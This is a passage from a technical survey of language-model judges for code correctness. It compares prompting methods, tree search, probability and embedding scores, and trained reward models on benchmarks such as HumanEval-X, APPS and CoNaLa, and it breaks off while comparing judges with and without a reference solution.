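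ICE-Score came last partly because its grades were converted to verdicts. Only a 4 counted as "correct", so a program graded 3, like the `anti_shuffle` loop, would be rejected. ICE-Score also had a lower Kendall's tau than the bare question (0.475 versus 0.570), but ties in pass-or-fail labels give yes-or-no judges an advantage on that measure. Grading may therefore be no worse than asking a bare question. The evidence that CodeJudge beats the bare question is stronger, because both return a verdict.

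Weaker models gained more from the two calls. In the same format, Tong and Zhang's results, averaged over the five languages, rose from 55.1 to 72.2 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 77.7 to 83.6 percent for the larger Llama-3-70B. The two calls took longer because of the extra writing. With GPT-3.5, they averaged 2.4 seconds per candidate, compared with 1.1 seconds for the single call with the error list.

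Crupi and colleagues found much less benefit when they tried CodeJudge's two calls on CoderEval in the NL-only format. They compared the two calls with three other prompts: one for a verdict and a rationale, one for the verdict alone, and a standard chain-of-thought prompt. In the chain-of-thought prompt, the model reasons step by step, then gets its reasoning back with a request for the answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa against the test labels.

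| Prompt | GPT-4-turbo, Java | GPT-4-turbo, Python | GPT-3.5-turbo, Java | GPT-3.5-turbo, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and rationale | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Verdict only | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| CodeJudge's two calls | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With about 1,400 candidates per language, chance can move a kappa by roughly 0.05, so most of these differences mean little. Reasoning before answering ranks first in three of the four columns, but no prompt made either model a good judge on this benchmark, whose problems come from real projects and are harder than those in HumanEval. A longer prompt seems to help most when the model can nearly do the task but answers too soon. He et al. attribute such conflicting findings across the field to differences in datasets, prompts and model settings, and all three differ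 here.

The version of the model can matter more than the prompt. Zhuo's paper reports a per-problem tau of 0.554 between ICE-Score and the CoNaLa ratings when the prompt includes a reference solution. When Tong and Zhang reran ICE-Score on CoNaLa a year later, they got 0.253. Without a reference, the drop was smaller, from 0.556 to 0.462. Both papers used GPT-3.5-turbo, but probably not the same version. The match-based metrics hardly changed between the two papers, with BLEU going from 0.439 to 0.437 and CodeBLEU staying at 0.292, so the data and the statistic do not explain the drop. Anyone who reports a judge's accuracy should therefore name the exact model version and measure again whenever the provider replaces it.

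### When more writing makes the verdict worse

Since written analysis helped, Tong and Zhang tried to get more of it by adding a chain-of-thought instruction to CodeJudge's two calls, then three worked examples (few-shot prompting), then both. Accuracy on HumanEval-X with GPT-3.5 fell each time. The baseline in this test differs slightly from the main result, probably because the sample is smaller.

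| Prompt | Ref+NL | NL-only |
|---|---|---|
| CodeJudge's two calls | 81.63% | 74.43% |
| With chain-of-thought | 78.60% | 72.16% |
| With three examples | 77.84% | 69.89% |
| With both | 77.27% | 69.51% |

All the accuracies are multiples of 1/528, so the sample was probably 528 candidates, and a fall of three points is 16 verdicts. Some of that fall may be due to chance, but Tong and Zhang read the outputs and found two mechanisms that would produce it.

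A model can commit to a verdict too early and then defend it. In one HumanEval task, for example, the code must find the largest integer in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value. The candidate solution correctly counts each number's occurrences and compares that count with the number. But the model begins its analysis by stating that the code does not do everything required, then supports this with the false claim that the code ignores how often each number occurs.

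The other problem is that the model repairs the code and grades the repair. Another task asks for the last vowel between two consonants in a word, and the candidate is an empty function. In its analysis, the model notes this, writes its own full solution, and concludes that "this code snippet covers the required functionalities". The second call receives only the analysis, so the model cannot tell that this conclusion is about a different program. The standard CodeJudge prompt forbids corrected versions, but the model sometimes ignored this when given the chain-of-thought instruction. Tong and Zhang suggest that with fewer than four worked examples, the model may follow those examples too closely.

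Zhuo got the opposite result by ending the ICE-Score prompt with a request for a step-by-step evaluation. On CoNaLa, with a reference solution, this raised the pooled tau from 0.539 to 0.583. The two results are compatible because ICE-Score otherwise leaves no room for reasoning, whereas CodeJudge already has an analysis stage that another instruction can only disrupt. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, without the step-by-step request, helped more, raising the pooled tau to 0.632.

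Asking a model to explain its verdict and fix the code can make the verdict less accurate. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025, on more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. They used three natural-language-only prompts. The shortest asks only whether the code meets the requirement, a longer one also asks for an explanation, and the longest asks for both an explanation and a fix. The more detailed prompts led to more misjudgements. An earlier study with the same three designs, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), reports that GPT-4o recognized 52.4 percent of the correct HumanEval programs as correct with the shortest prompt and only 11.0 percent with the longest.

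The longest prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation cannot improve a verdict it has already written. The prompt also requests an explanation and a fix only if the answer is "No". A "Yes" leaves two of the three steps empty, which may push the model towards "No". A prompt that asks for the analysis first, and for the same amount of writing either way, avoids both problems.

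GPT-4o's 52.4 percent with the shortest prompt is surprisingly low, so the setup may have contributed to the errors. In *MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the smaller GPT-4o-mini correctly judged 82 percent of the Python candidates from HumanEval-X when given a bare question without a reference solution. The two samples contain different mixes of correct and wrong programs, which could explain part of the gap. In their longest prompt, Jin and Chen also tell the model to ignore indentation errors, which suggests that some of the programs may have had them.

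### Searching over lines of analysis

MCTS-Judge replaces the single analysis with many short ones. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game programs. The method explores a tree of possible moves and returns more often to those that have worked well. Here, each move checks the candidate from one angle, such as whether the logic is sound or whether the code does everything the description requires. The model writes a brief analysis for each check and ends it with a yes or a no. At each point in the tree, the search can perform the next check or skip it.

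A path of up to nine such moves makes one line of analysis, and the search builds eight of them. To decide which branch to follow, it usually picks the node $s$ with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(s) = \frac{Q(s)}{N(s)} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}(s)}{N(s)}}$$

where $Q(s)$ is the total reward of all paths through the node, $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $\alpha$ is 3. The first term favours branches with good results and the second favours branches that the search has neglected. In the remaining cases, about one in ten, the model itself says whether the next check is worth adding. At the end of a path, a majority vote over its checks and one overall assessment gives the path's verdict.

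The search in MCTS-Judge also needs a reward, which has to come from simulated tests because the system never runs code. Before the search begins, GPT-4o writes test cases from the description, and the system keeps only those that GPT-4o approves in five separate reviews. At the end of each path, the judge takes three of the test inputs and traces the code line by line to work out what it would return. It does this seven times per input and takes the most common result. If these results match the expected outputs on all three tests, the candidate counts as correct. A path earns a reward of 1.1 if its verdict agrees with this simulated test run and nothing otherwise. The final verdict comes from a path drawn at random, with higher-reward paths more likely to be chosen.

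These settings spread the search widely. Suppose six paths have passed through a node. Five performed the next check and earned 1.1 points each, and one skipped it and earned nothing. The values are 2.90 for performing the check and 4.02 for skipping it, so the search returns to the branch that earned nothing. With only eight paths, the search has little chance to concentrate on the better ones.

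Wang, Ji and colleagues tested the method against the simpler prompts. The table gives accuracies on HumanEval-X in the Ref+NL format, averaged over five languages.

| Model | Bare question | ICE-Score | CodeJudge | MCTS-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 62.3% | 72.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.7% | 74.1% | 81.1% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 65.8% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 79.9% |
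| Codestral-22B | 70.2% | 67.3% | 72.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.2% | 83.8% | 85.8% | 87.4% |

MCTS-Judge scores highest with every model, but its advantage over the bare question shrinks from 14 points with DeepSeek-Coder to 2 with GPT-4o-mini. CodeJudge's advantage with GPT-4o-mini is under one point. OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini reached 92.4 percent without tree search, higher than every entry in the table.

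The most striking gain came on 100 competition-level problems from APPS, where MCTS-Judge raised DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy from 41 percent with the bare question to 80 percent. The starting accuracy is worse than a coin toss, which makes the improvement look larger. Removing parts of the method suggests where the gain comes from. A majority vote over all the checks, without a search, gave 54 percent. Tree search with rewards based on the model's agreement with itself or on its assessment of its own reasoning gave 65 percent. Adding the simulated tests raised this to 78 percent, and letting the model help choose branches raised it to 80 percent. With 100 problems, the margin of error on the last figure is about 8 points either way, so the gain from 78 to 80 percent may be chance, and the lead over o1-preview (75 percent) and o1-mini (78 percent) may be too.

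Much of the method's performance therefore comes from the simulated tests, and a stronger model than the judge, GPT-4o, writes them. Tests alone were not enough, since GPT-4o scored only 55 percent on the same problems using generated tests and simulated runs without the search.

The total computation is hard to estimate. The paper reports 2,065 reasoning tokens per APPS problem, against 5,631 for o1-preview. It adds only 412 for the simulated runs, because they can run in parallel. The settings specify 21 simulated runs at the end of each path, so the method presumably uses much more computation than the token count suggests.

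The paper's worked example also shows a weakness. The task is to check whether two words have the same characters, and the candidate code compares their sorted letters. This code fails the tests because "aab" and "ab" contain the same characters but differ when sorted. With only the bare question, the model's verdict is "correct". With MCTS-Judge, five of eight checks correctly return "wrong". However, one of the five relies on a formal requirement to ignore how often each letter occurs, and that requirement is not in the printed description. The model may have inferred it from the task's examples or remembered the benchmark.

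### Reading a score from probabilities or embeddings

All the designs so far ask the model for an answer, but there are also ways to get a score without asking for one. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the alternatives in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, using 150 outputs each from code generation, code translation and code summarization. Two people rated every output from 1 to 5.

A probability-based method gives the model the description and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the candidate itself. For a candidate with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and a description $d$, the basic score is the average log-probability

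$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(c_k \mid d, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

Scoring code by the probability a model assigns to it assumes that better code is more probable. This can give a low score to a correct but unusual solution and a high score to a common mistake. Embedding-based methods, such as CodeBERTScore, need a reference solution.

For code generation, the correlations (Pearson's $r$) with the human ratings were:

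| Method | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best embedding-based method | UniXcoder | 0.47 |
| Best probability-based method | davinci-002 | 0.45 |
| Asking for a score | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.28 |
| Asking for a score | GPT-4o | 0.57 |
| Asking 20 times and averaging | GPT-4o | 0.63 |
| Asking for a score | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.69 |
| METEOR, a match-based metric | none | 0.66 |

Asking a large model for a score worked better than using probabilities or embeddings, but the comparison is not entirely fair because each approach used a different model. Wang, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for scores. They had to take probabilities from davinci-002, a much older model, because OpenAI's later models do not return probabilities for text in the prompt. The embeddings came from UniXcoder, a small encoder. When they asked a small model for a score, it did worse than either alternative. The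 model's size and quality may explain as much of the result as the scoring method.

More elaborate methods helped modestly. Averaging 20 samples raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.06, as did BatchEval, which scores ten outputs at a time over five rounds. Asking DeepSeek-V2.5 once still worked better than either method did with GPT-4o. For code translation, BatchEval raised GPT-4o's correlation of 0.79 by only 0.02.

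Even the best judge barely beat METEOR on code generation. Wang, Guo and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, where the hard part is calling a project's own functions with the right arguments. METEOR picks up these details by comparing the code's text with a reference solution, while the judges saw no reference and knew little about those functions. The human ratings also cover readability and other qualities, so the figures do not measure functional correctness alone.

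### Prompts for reasoning models

A reasoning model works through the problem before it answers, whatever the prompt, which should make much of what CodeJudge adds redundant. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with four prompts, all in the NL-only format: the bare question, a chain-of-thought prompt, ICE-Score reduced to a 0 or 1, and CodeJudge's two calls. The models judged 2,952 candidate solutions to problems from HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use many software libraries. General models such as GPT-4o were sensitive to the choice of prompt and needed elaborate ones to do well. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and its smaller derivatives managed with simple prompts.

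Jin and Chen's finding that explanations hurt may not carry over to reasoning models, which can finish their analysis before writing a verdict even if the prompt asks for the verdict first. None of the five models they tested was built specifically for reasoning, and most of the other prompt comparisons date from before such models were common. With a current reasoning model, it is sensible to start with a bare question and a clear definition of "correct", and to keep additions only if they improve the model's judgments on candidates with known test results.

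With any model, you can also ask several times and take a majority vote. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) does this for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Its judge, a small reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, reads only the requirement and the candidate code. The system samples three chains of reasoning for each candidate and takes the majority verdict. If each chain were right 80 percent of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 89.6 percent of the time. The real gain will be smaller because chains from one model tend to share misunderstandings, and voting doesn't correct an error that most of the chains make.

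Letting the judge look things up can correct some errors that voting leaves in place. The judge in *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) can use a search tool to check factual claims, such as how a standard library function behaves, before it grades from 1 to 10 on a scale with written descriptions. It grades a model's reasoning about a coding task instead of the code, so its results provide little evidence about accuracy on candidate code. But the same tool would suit a judge when the candidate code calls a library the judge doesn't know, since more reasoning can't supply the missing facts.

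## How to train a model to predict test results

Developers can run tests once on many candidates and train a model to predict the results from the code, whereas prompting leaves the model unchanged. The trained model can then score new candidates that have no tests. CodeScore, which Dong and colleagues first posted in 2023, does this with a small encoder, a model that turns text into vectors and doesn't generate text. Later judges start from larger language models. Some learn from pairs of better and worse programs, and others learn to write an analysis before the verdict.

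### How CodeScore turns code into a score

CodeScore's encoder is UniXcoder. Its input is one sequence of at most 1,024 tokens: an opening marker, the candidate, a separator, the reference solution, another separator and the description. The Ref-only format omits the description, and the NL-only format omits the reference solution.

Each layer $k$ of the encoder produces a vector $e_t^k$ for every token $t$. CodeScore combines the vectors from all $l$ layers into a weighted sum,

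$$e_t = \gamma \sum_{k=1}^{l} h^k e_t^k$$

and learns the weights $h^k$ and the scale $\gamma$ during training. It then keeps only the vector for the opening marker, which serves as a summary of the whole sequence, and passes it through three more layers. The last of these has two outputs. One is the predicted pass ratio $\hat{s}$. The other is $\hat{p}$, the probability that the candidate runs without an error on every test input. The second output is useful because a pass ratio of 0 covers both a program that returns wrong answers and one that never starts.

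If the true pass ratio is $s$, and the executability $e$ is 1 for a candidate that runs on every input and 0 for any other, the loss is a squared error plus a negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L} = (\hat{s} - s)^2 - e \log \hat{p} - (1-e)\log(1-\hat{p})$$

The `second_largest` candidate from the start of this reference passes two of its four tests and crashes on [7], so $s$ is 0.5 and $e$ is 0. If the model predicts a pass ratio of 0.8 and a 0.6 probability of running cleanly, the loss is 0.09 + 0.92 = 1.01. The first term cannot exceed 1, but the second has no upper limit, so a confident mistake about crashes adds more to the loss than any mistake about the pass ratio.

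Each training example goes through the model in all three input formats, and the total loss is the sum of the three:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Uni}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Ref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Ref+NL}}$$

Training on the sum worked better than training on one format at a time. On the APPS data, it raised the Spearman correlation for Ref+NL input from 0.542 to 0.704.

### Where the labels came from

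Dong and colleagues took problems from APPS, MBPP and HumanEval and collected more than 20 candidates per problem on average. The candidates came from CodeGen, InCoder and Codex, three families of code models from 2021 and 2022. For HumanEval they added StarCoder, Code Llama and GPT-4, all from 2023. To make tests from the reference solutions, they enumerated many inputs of the same type as those in the existing tests. This gave an average of 181 tests per problem for APPS, 102 for MBPP and 108 for HumanEval. They called the resulting datasets APPS-Eval, MBPP-Eval and HE-Eval.

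The model was trained on 267,162 APPS candidates. For MBPP-Eval, it was trained further on 15,679 examples from that dataset. It was not trained on HE-Eval, so those results test how well it transfers. The table gives results for Ref+NL input. The last row is calculated from the share of correct candidates.

| | APPS-Eval | MBPP-Eval | HE-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScore, Spearman | 0.704 | 0.603 | 0.660 |
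| Best match-based or embedding metric | 0.180 | 0.290 | 0.331 |
| Running only the original tests | 0.411 (13 tests) | 0.683 (3 tests) | 0.698 (8 tests) |
| Candidates that pass every test | 0.11% | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| Pairs with one correct and one wrong candidate | 0.2% | 14% | 27% |

CodeScore performs much better than every metric that measures similarity to a reference. On APPS-Eval, its predictions of the pass ratio, which ranges from 0 to 1, were off by 0.104 on average. Always predicting 0 would give an average error of 0.179, which is the average pass ratio.

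The executability output also did well, with accuracy, precision and F1 above 90 percent on HE-Eval. But the paper's example is a program with mismatched parentheses, which a parser can find without running the code. Programs that crash only on certain inputs are harder to detect.

### What CodeScore's correlation measures

Running all the APPS-Eval tests takes about 500 times as long as running CodeScore, but it is more practical to run only the few tests that came with each problem. On MBPP-Eval and HE-Eval, this gave a higher correlation than CodeScore, even with three tests per problem. It was much slower than CodeScore but still manageable. For 4,221 candidates, the original HumanEval tests took about an hour, while CodeScore took about a minute. For 3,000 candidates, the original MBPP tests took about a quarter of an hour, while CodeScore took about 18 seconds.

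CodeScore beat the original tests only on APPS-Eval, where the comparison favours it. Both were scored against results on the generated tests, and CodeScore had been trained on a quarter of a million examples of how candidates do on tests of that kind. The 13 original tests also seem to be harder, since candidates passed 9.8 percent of them and 17.9 percent of the generated ones. A low correlation between the two sets may reflect this difference in difficulty as much as a shortage of tests.

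The high correlation on APPS-Eval is also little evidence that CodeScore can recognize correct code. Of the 33,395 candidate programs in the test set, only about 37 passed all their tests. If CodeScore had ranked all 37 last, the Spearman coefficient would have dropped by about 0.01. The 0.704 therefore measures how well CodeScore orders wrong programs, such as ranking one that passes 40 percent of its tests above one that passes none. That is useful for tracking the progress of a weak generator, but someone deciding whether to accept a program needs to know whether the judge can tell a correct program from one that fails a single edge case.

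HE-Eval is more informative because about 670 of its candidates are correct. The correlation of 0.660 on it shows that some of the skill carries over to new problems. But in most pairs of HE-Eval candidates, both are wrong or both are correct. True and false positive rates for CodeScore's main output would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give them.

### Learning from pairs

Most later trained judges are reward models. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where such a model's score serves as the reward for training a generator. A typical one is a language model whose last layer produces a single number $r(d, c)$ for a description and a candidate. It learns from pairs of candidates for the same problem, a better one $c^+$ and a worse one $c^-$, through the Bradley-Terry loss:

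$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(d, c^+) - r(d, c^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the better program scores 3 and the worse one 1, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, it is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Unlike CodeScore's predicted pass ratio, a score of 3 has no fixed meaning, and this loss does not make scores for different problems comparable. The scores can still be used to pick the best of several candidates for one problem, but for a yes-or-no verdict, someone has to set a cut-off using candidates with known test results.

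The choice of pairs determines which differences the judge learns. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) built its pairs without human-written tests. GPT-4o-mini rewrote about 124,000 coding questions and proposed around 20 tests for each. A stronger code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then wrote a solution to each question, and *ACECODER* discarded every test that the solution failed. It also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, leaving 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each. Filtering tests this way removes many incorrect ones, but it can also remove valid ones when the stronger model's solution is wrong.

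The training data for the 7B version of AceCodeRM, a judge of generated code, came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the same model that was then trained to be the judge. The model generated 16 programs per question. Two programs formed a pair only if the better one passed more than 80 percent of the tests, the worse one passed at least one test, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points. This gave about 307,000 pairs from 46,618 questions. Training took 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

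Under this rule, the worse program in a pair passes less than 60 percent of its tests. AceCodeRM therefore never learns from a pair with one correct program and one nearly correct one. It may also learn to prefer a program that fails up to a fifth of its tests, as long as the other is much worse.

Zeng and colleagues tested the judge by letting it pick one of 64 candidates. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over several benchmarks. A perfect judge would solve every problem with at least one correct candidate.

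| Generator | One answer, no sampling | AceCodeRM-7B's pick | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.8% | 38.6% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 49.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 78.9% |

The judge was trained only on code from the Qwen model, but it also improved results with Mistral and Llama, so it transfers to other generators, at least weaker ones. It achieved 39 percent of the possible improvement with Mistral but only 11 percent with Qwen, the strongest of the three. On HumanEval+, its picks from Qwen's candidates were slightly worse than Qwen's single answer.

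### Stricter labels and harder pairs

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) were stricter, requiring the better program in each pair to pass every test and the worse one to fail at least one. Their 24,000 problems came from DeepCoder, a collection whose tests accept a known correct solution. They trained a generator on these problems by reinforcement learning and saved the programs it wrote during training. Discarding the programs from the first 100 of 250 training steps left 52,574 pairs. They also added pairs whose worse program solved a different problem, to teach the judge to check whether the code fits the description.

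The judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters. After training, it was tested on pairs of one correct and one wrong program, and it scored the correct one higher in 87.9 percent of them. These programs came from the same generator and problem collection as the training pairs, so the figure probably overstates the judge's accuracy on other code.

To test the strict rule, Zhu and colleagues trained a second version that treated any program passing more than 70 percent of its tests as correct. When the strict version picked from eight candidates, the average share of problems solved was 42.9 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for the looser version. This difference is too small to show which rule is better. The quality of the tests seems to matter more. A version trained on problems with machine-written tests worked worse for training a generator,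 which solved 11.6 percent of problems from the contest site Codeforces instead of 16.0 percent.

Pairs can also come from sources other than test results. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) collected more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages. Many consist of a file before and after a change on GitHub, where several language models had agreed on the purpose of the change. Others come from programming contests or from correct programs into which a model had inserted bugs. Nobody has to run the GitHub code, so this approach works for programs that are hard to build. However, the labels are noisier, because a commit that fixes one bug may leave others in place. The pairs also cover speed, memory use, readability and security, and a line in the prompt specifies which criterion the judge should apply.

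Their loss adds two terms to Bradley-Terry:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) - \lambda \log p(c^+ \mid d) + \mu\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$$

Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two scores. The second term keeps the model able to write the better program, which protects what it already knew about code. The third pulls the midpoint of the two scores towards zero and so removes the freedom to add a constant to both. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would reward scores far from zero if $\mu$ is positive.)

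Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs and tested more than 40 existing reward models on it. The accuracies below are for functional correctness, where random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Themis | 32B | 94.27% |
| Themis | 8B | 91.75% |
| CodeScaler | 8B | 87.42% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, before CodeScaler's training | 8B | 87.25% |
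| AceCodeRM | 7B | 82.48% |
| AceCodeRM | 32B | 73.67% |

CodeScaler's extra training on contest code added almost nothing here, though it had added 3.3 points on code in RM-Bench, an older benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used. The larger AceCodeRM also did worse than the smaller one, even though the larger one picked better candidates in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. Most existing judges did much worse on bug fixes from GitHub than on contest code, which may explain part of both results. Themis leads partly because about half of the correctness pairs come from RunBugRun, a collection of contest bug fixes that also supplied some of Themis's training data.

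Paul and colleagues conclude that most reward models cannot distinguish degrees of partial correctness. This is plausible given how researchers chose the pairs for earlier judges, but the evidence is only 37 pairs, so each pair changes a judge's accuracy by 2.7 points.

### Learning to reason before the verdict

In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained CODE-DITING, a judge that writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, unlike a reward model that outputs only a number. They used distillation, training models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion.

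Yang and colleagues had two small Qwen models write solutions to problems from three training collections, then ran tests to label each solution correct or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 judged each solution given only the problem description and the code. They kept its reasoning only if the verdict matched the test label and a second model found no contradictions or invented facts in it. Balancing correct and wrong programs left 17,000 examples. Fine-tuning on these makes the small model more likely to produce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and verdict. Filtering improves the examples, but it also removes every program that DeepSeek-R1 misjudged, and those are likely to be among the hardest to judge.

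To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a $d \times k$ matrix and a chosen rank $r$, training $B$ and $A$ means training $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. Setting the starting values of $B$ and $A$ from the largest components of $W_0$ improved results on two of the three test sets.

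On the candidates that Yang and colleagues had used to compare prompts, the average accuracies were:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always giving the more common verdict | 0.669 |
| 7B model before training | 0.737 |
| GPT-4o with its best prompt | 0.795 |
| CODE-DITING 7B | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a bare question | 0.834 |

CODE-DITING's figure is for a majority vote over seven answers, so not all of the improvement over the untrained model comes from training. Small Qwen and DeepSeek models generated the test candidates, and some of the same models also generated the training candidates. The results therefore don't show how well the judge would do on code from a much stronger generator.

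Reinforcement learning can go beyond imitation because it rewards any reasoning that leads to the right verdict. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained judges to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. In their full method, the model writes 16 answers for each list. An answer earns 1 point for the right choice, 0 for a wrong one, and loses a point if it has the wrong format. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

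$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward. If 4 of 16 answers are right and the rest are wrong, the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones -0.58. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that list.

The training lists contained code from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and every wrong program failed at least half its tests. Separate test lists contained code from larger models, wrong programs that passed 70 to 90 percent of their tests, or code altered to mislead the judge. Written reasoning did little for the smallest judges, with 1.5 billion parameters, but was essential for those with 14 billion, and it mattered most on the nearly correct programs. The 14-billion-parameter judges could do almost as well with less than a fifth of the training compute by learning from a fixed set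 of good and bad answers instead of generating new ones throughout training.

Paul and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that models with a numerical output judged code better than models that wrote an analysis and a grade. But their judges scored each program on its own, and a written grade has only a few possible values, so two programs often tie. Aletheia's judges compared programs side by side and only had to name the best.

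### When training is better than prompting

Trained judges with a numerical output run very quickly. CodeScore takes about 0.03 seconds per candidate, and CodeScaler about 0.04 seconds on an A100 GPU. CODE-DITING's 7B version takes 0.3 seconds for one answer and about 2 seconds for seven on a smaller GPU. But training AceCodeRM took 192 GPU-hours. If a judge saves 2 seconds per candidate, a team would have to judge roughly 350,000 candidates to recover that time, not counting the work of making labels. Training a judge from scratch makes sense mainly for very large jobs, such as scoring millions of programs while training a generator. For smaller jobs, a team can download a trained judge or prompt an existing model.

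If a problem comes with even one good test, running it may be better than either. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues trained small reward models on pairs of correct and wrong programs and had them pick from 64 candidates for contest problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge picked a correct program for 6.3 percent of the problems. Discarding candidates that failed the first test and taking the most common of the rest gave 15.7 percent and was almost six times as fast. The full test suite gave 20.7 percent but was nearly eight times slower than the judge. The judge would compare better where each test run needs slow setup, such as starting a container. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing rewards for generated code on execution whenever tests are available.

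When there are no tests, a model can write them. In *Scoring Verifiers* (2025), the best test-writing models beat reward models, including the 32B AceCodeRM, on most measures. CodeScaler has since roughly matched one test-writing system at picking from eight candidates, in about a tenth of the time. That system used a 7B model to write its tests, so a stronger test writer might still beat CodeScaler.

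The evidence that trained judges transfer to other programming languages is thin. Zhu and colleagues had CodeScaler pick from eight candidate solutions to each HumanEval problem in five languages, and it matched or beat the general model Skywork-Reward-V2 in all five. Its largest advantage was 1.9 points, in Java, which is three problems out of 164. The general model evidently already had most of the ability to judge other languages.

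Trained judges also become outdated as generators improve. About 97 percent of the candidates in CodeScore's training data were wrong, many of them badly. Current models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to spot. To keep a trained judge up to date, its developers need test results for code from newer generators, so they still have to write and run tests. A team that prompts a model can switch to a newer one and recheck its accuracy on a smaller labelled sample.

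The comparisons with prompted models also go out of date. CODE-DITING beat GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by about one point, and DeepSeek-R1 was already more accurate than CODE-DITING without any training for the task. Before choosing a trained judge for its accuracy, a team should compare it with a current reasoning model on candidates from the generator the team uses.

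## What to show the judge: the description, a reference solution, or both

A judge that sees only the description has to work out from it what the code should do. A reference solution makes this easier, but a correct candidate may solve the task in a different way. He et al. write that providing a reference does not generally improve the judging of code, though they cite only one study for this. Other experiments found large gains. Judges, candidates and labels differ so much between studies that fair comparisons have to come from within a study that changes only whether the judge sees the reference.

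### A trained judge in all three formats

CodeScore, the small trained judge that predicts pass ratios, accepts the description, a reference solution, or both. Dong and colleagues could therefore score the same candidates three times, once with each format. They also trained separate versions on one format each. The table gives Spearman correlations between the predicted and true pass ratios.

| Input | Training | APPS-Eval | MBPP-Eval | HE-Eval |
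|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-only | This format alone | 0.636 | 0.449 | 0.563 |
| Ref-only | This format alone | 0.647 | 0.586 | 0.567 |
| Ref+NL | This format alone | 0.542 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
| NL-only | All three formats | 0.649 | 0.572 | 0.622 |
| Ref-only | All three formats | 0.669 | 0.600 | 0.638 |
| Ref+NL | All three formats | 0.704 | 0.603 | 0.660 |

With joint training, showing the judge both the reference and the description (Ref+NL) works best on every dataset and showing only the description (NL-only) works worst, but the gaps are small. Adding the reference to the description raises the correlation by 0.03 to 0.06. Adding the description to the reference helps more on datasets with longer descriptions. The gain is 0.003 on MBPP-Eval, where descriptions average 16 tokens, 0.022 on HE-Eval (62 tokens) and 0.035 on APPS-Eval (264 tokens). Three datasets are too few to establish a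 rule, but a one-line description probably adds little to what the reference already shows.

On APPS-Eval, the extra input helped only with joint training, and it is unclear why. On the other two datasets, the version trained only on Ref+NL (the reference solution plus the description) beat the other versions trained on a single format.

The format also affects how high the judge's scores are. HE-Eval candidates passed 37 percent of their tests on average. The jointly trained judge predicted 56 percent from the description alone, 43 percent from the reference alone and 47 percent from both. With the description alone, it ranked candidates almost as well as with the other formats, but it would approve far more code at a fixed cut-off score.

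These datasets favour formats that include a reference solution, because the datasets' expected outputs come from running one. When the reference and the description conflict, the label is based on the reference. The results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when the reference is wrong.

### Prompted judges with and without a reference

Tong and Zhang tested three prompts on four datasets, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Each cell shows Kendall's tau when the judge sees only the description (NL-only), then when it also sees a reference solution (Ref+NL).

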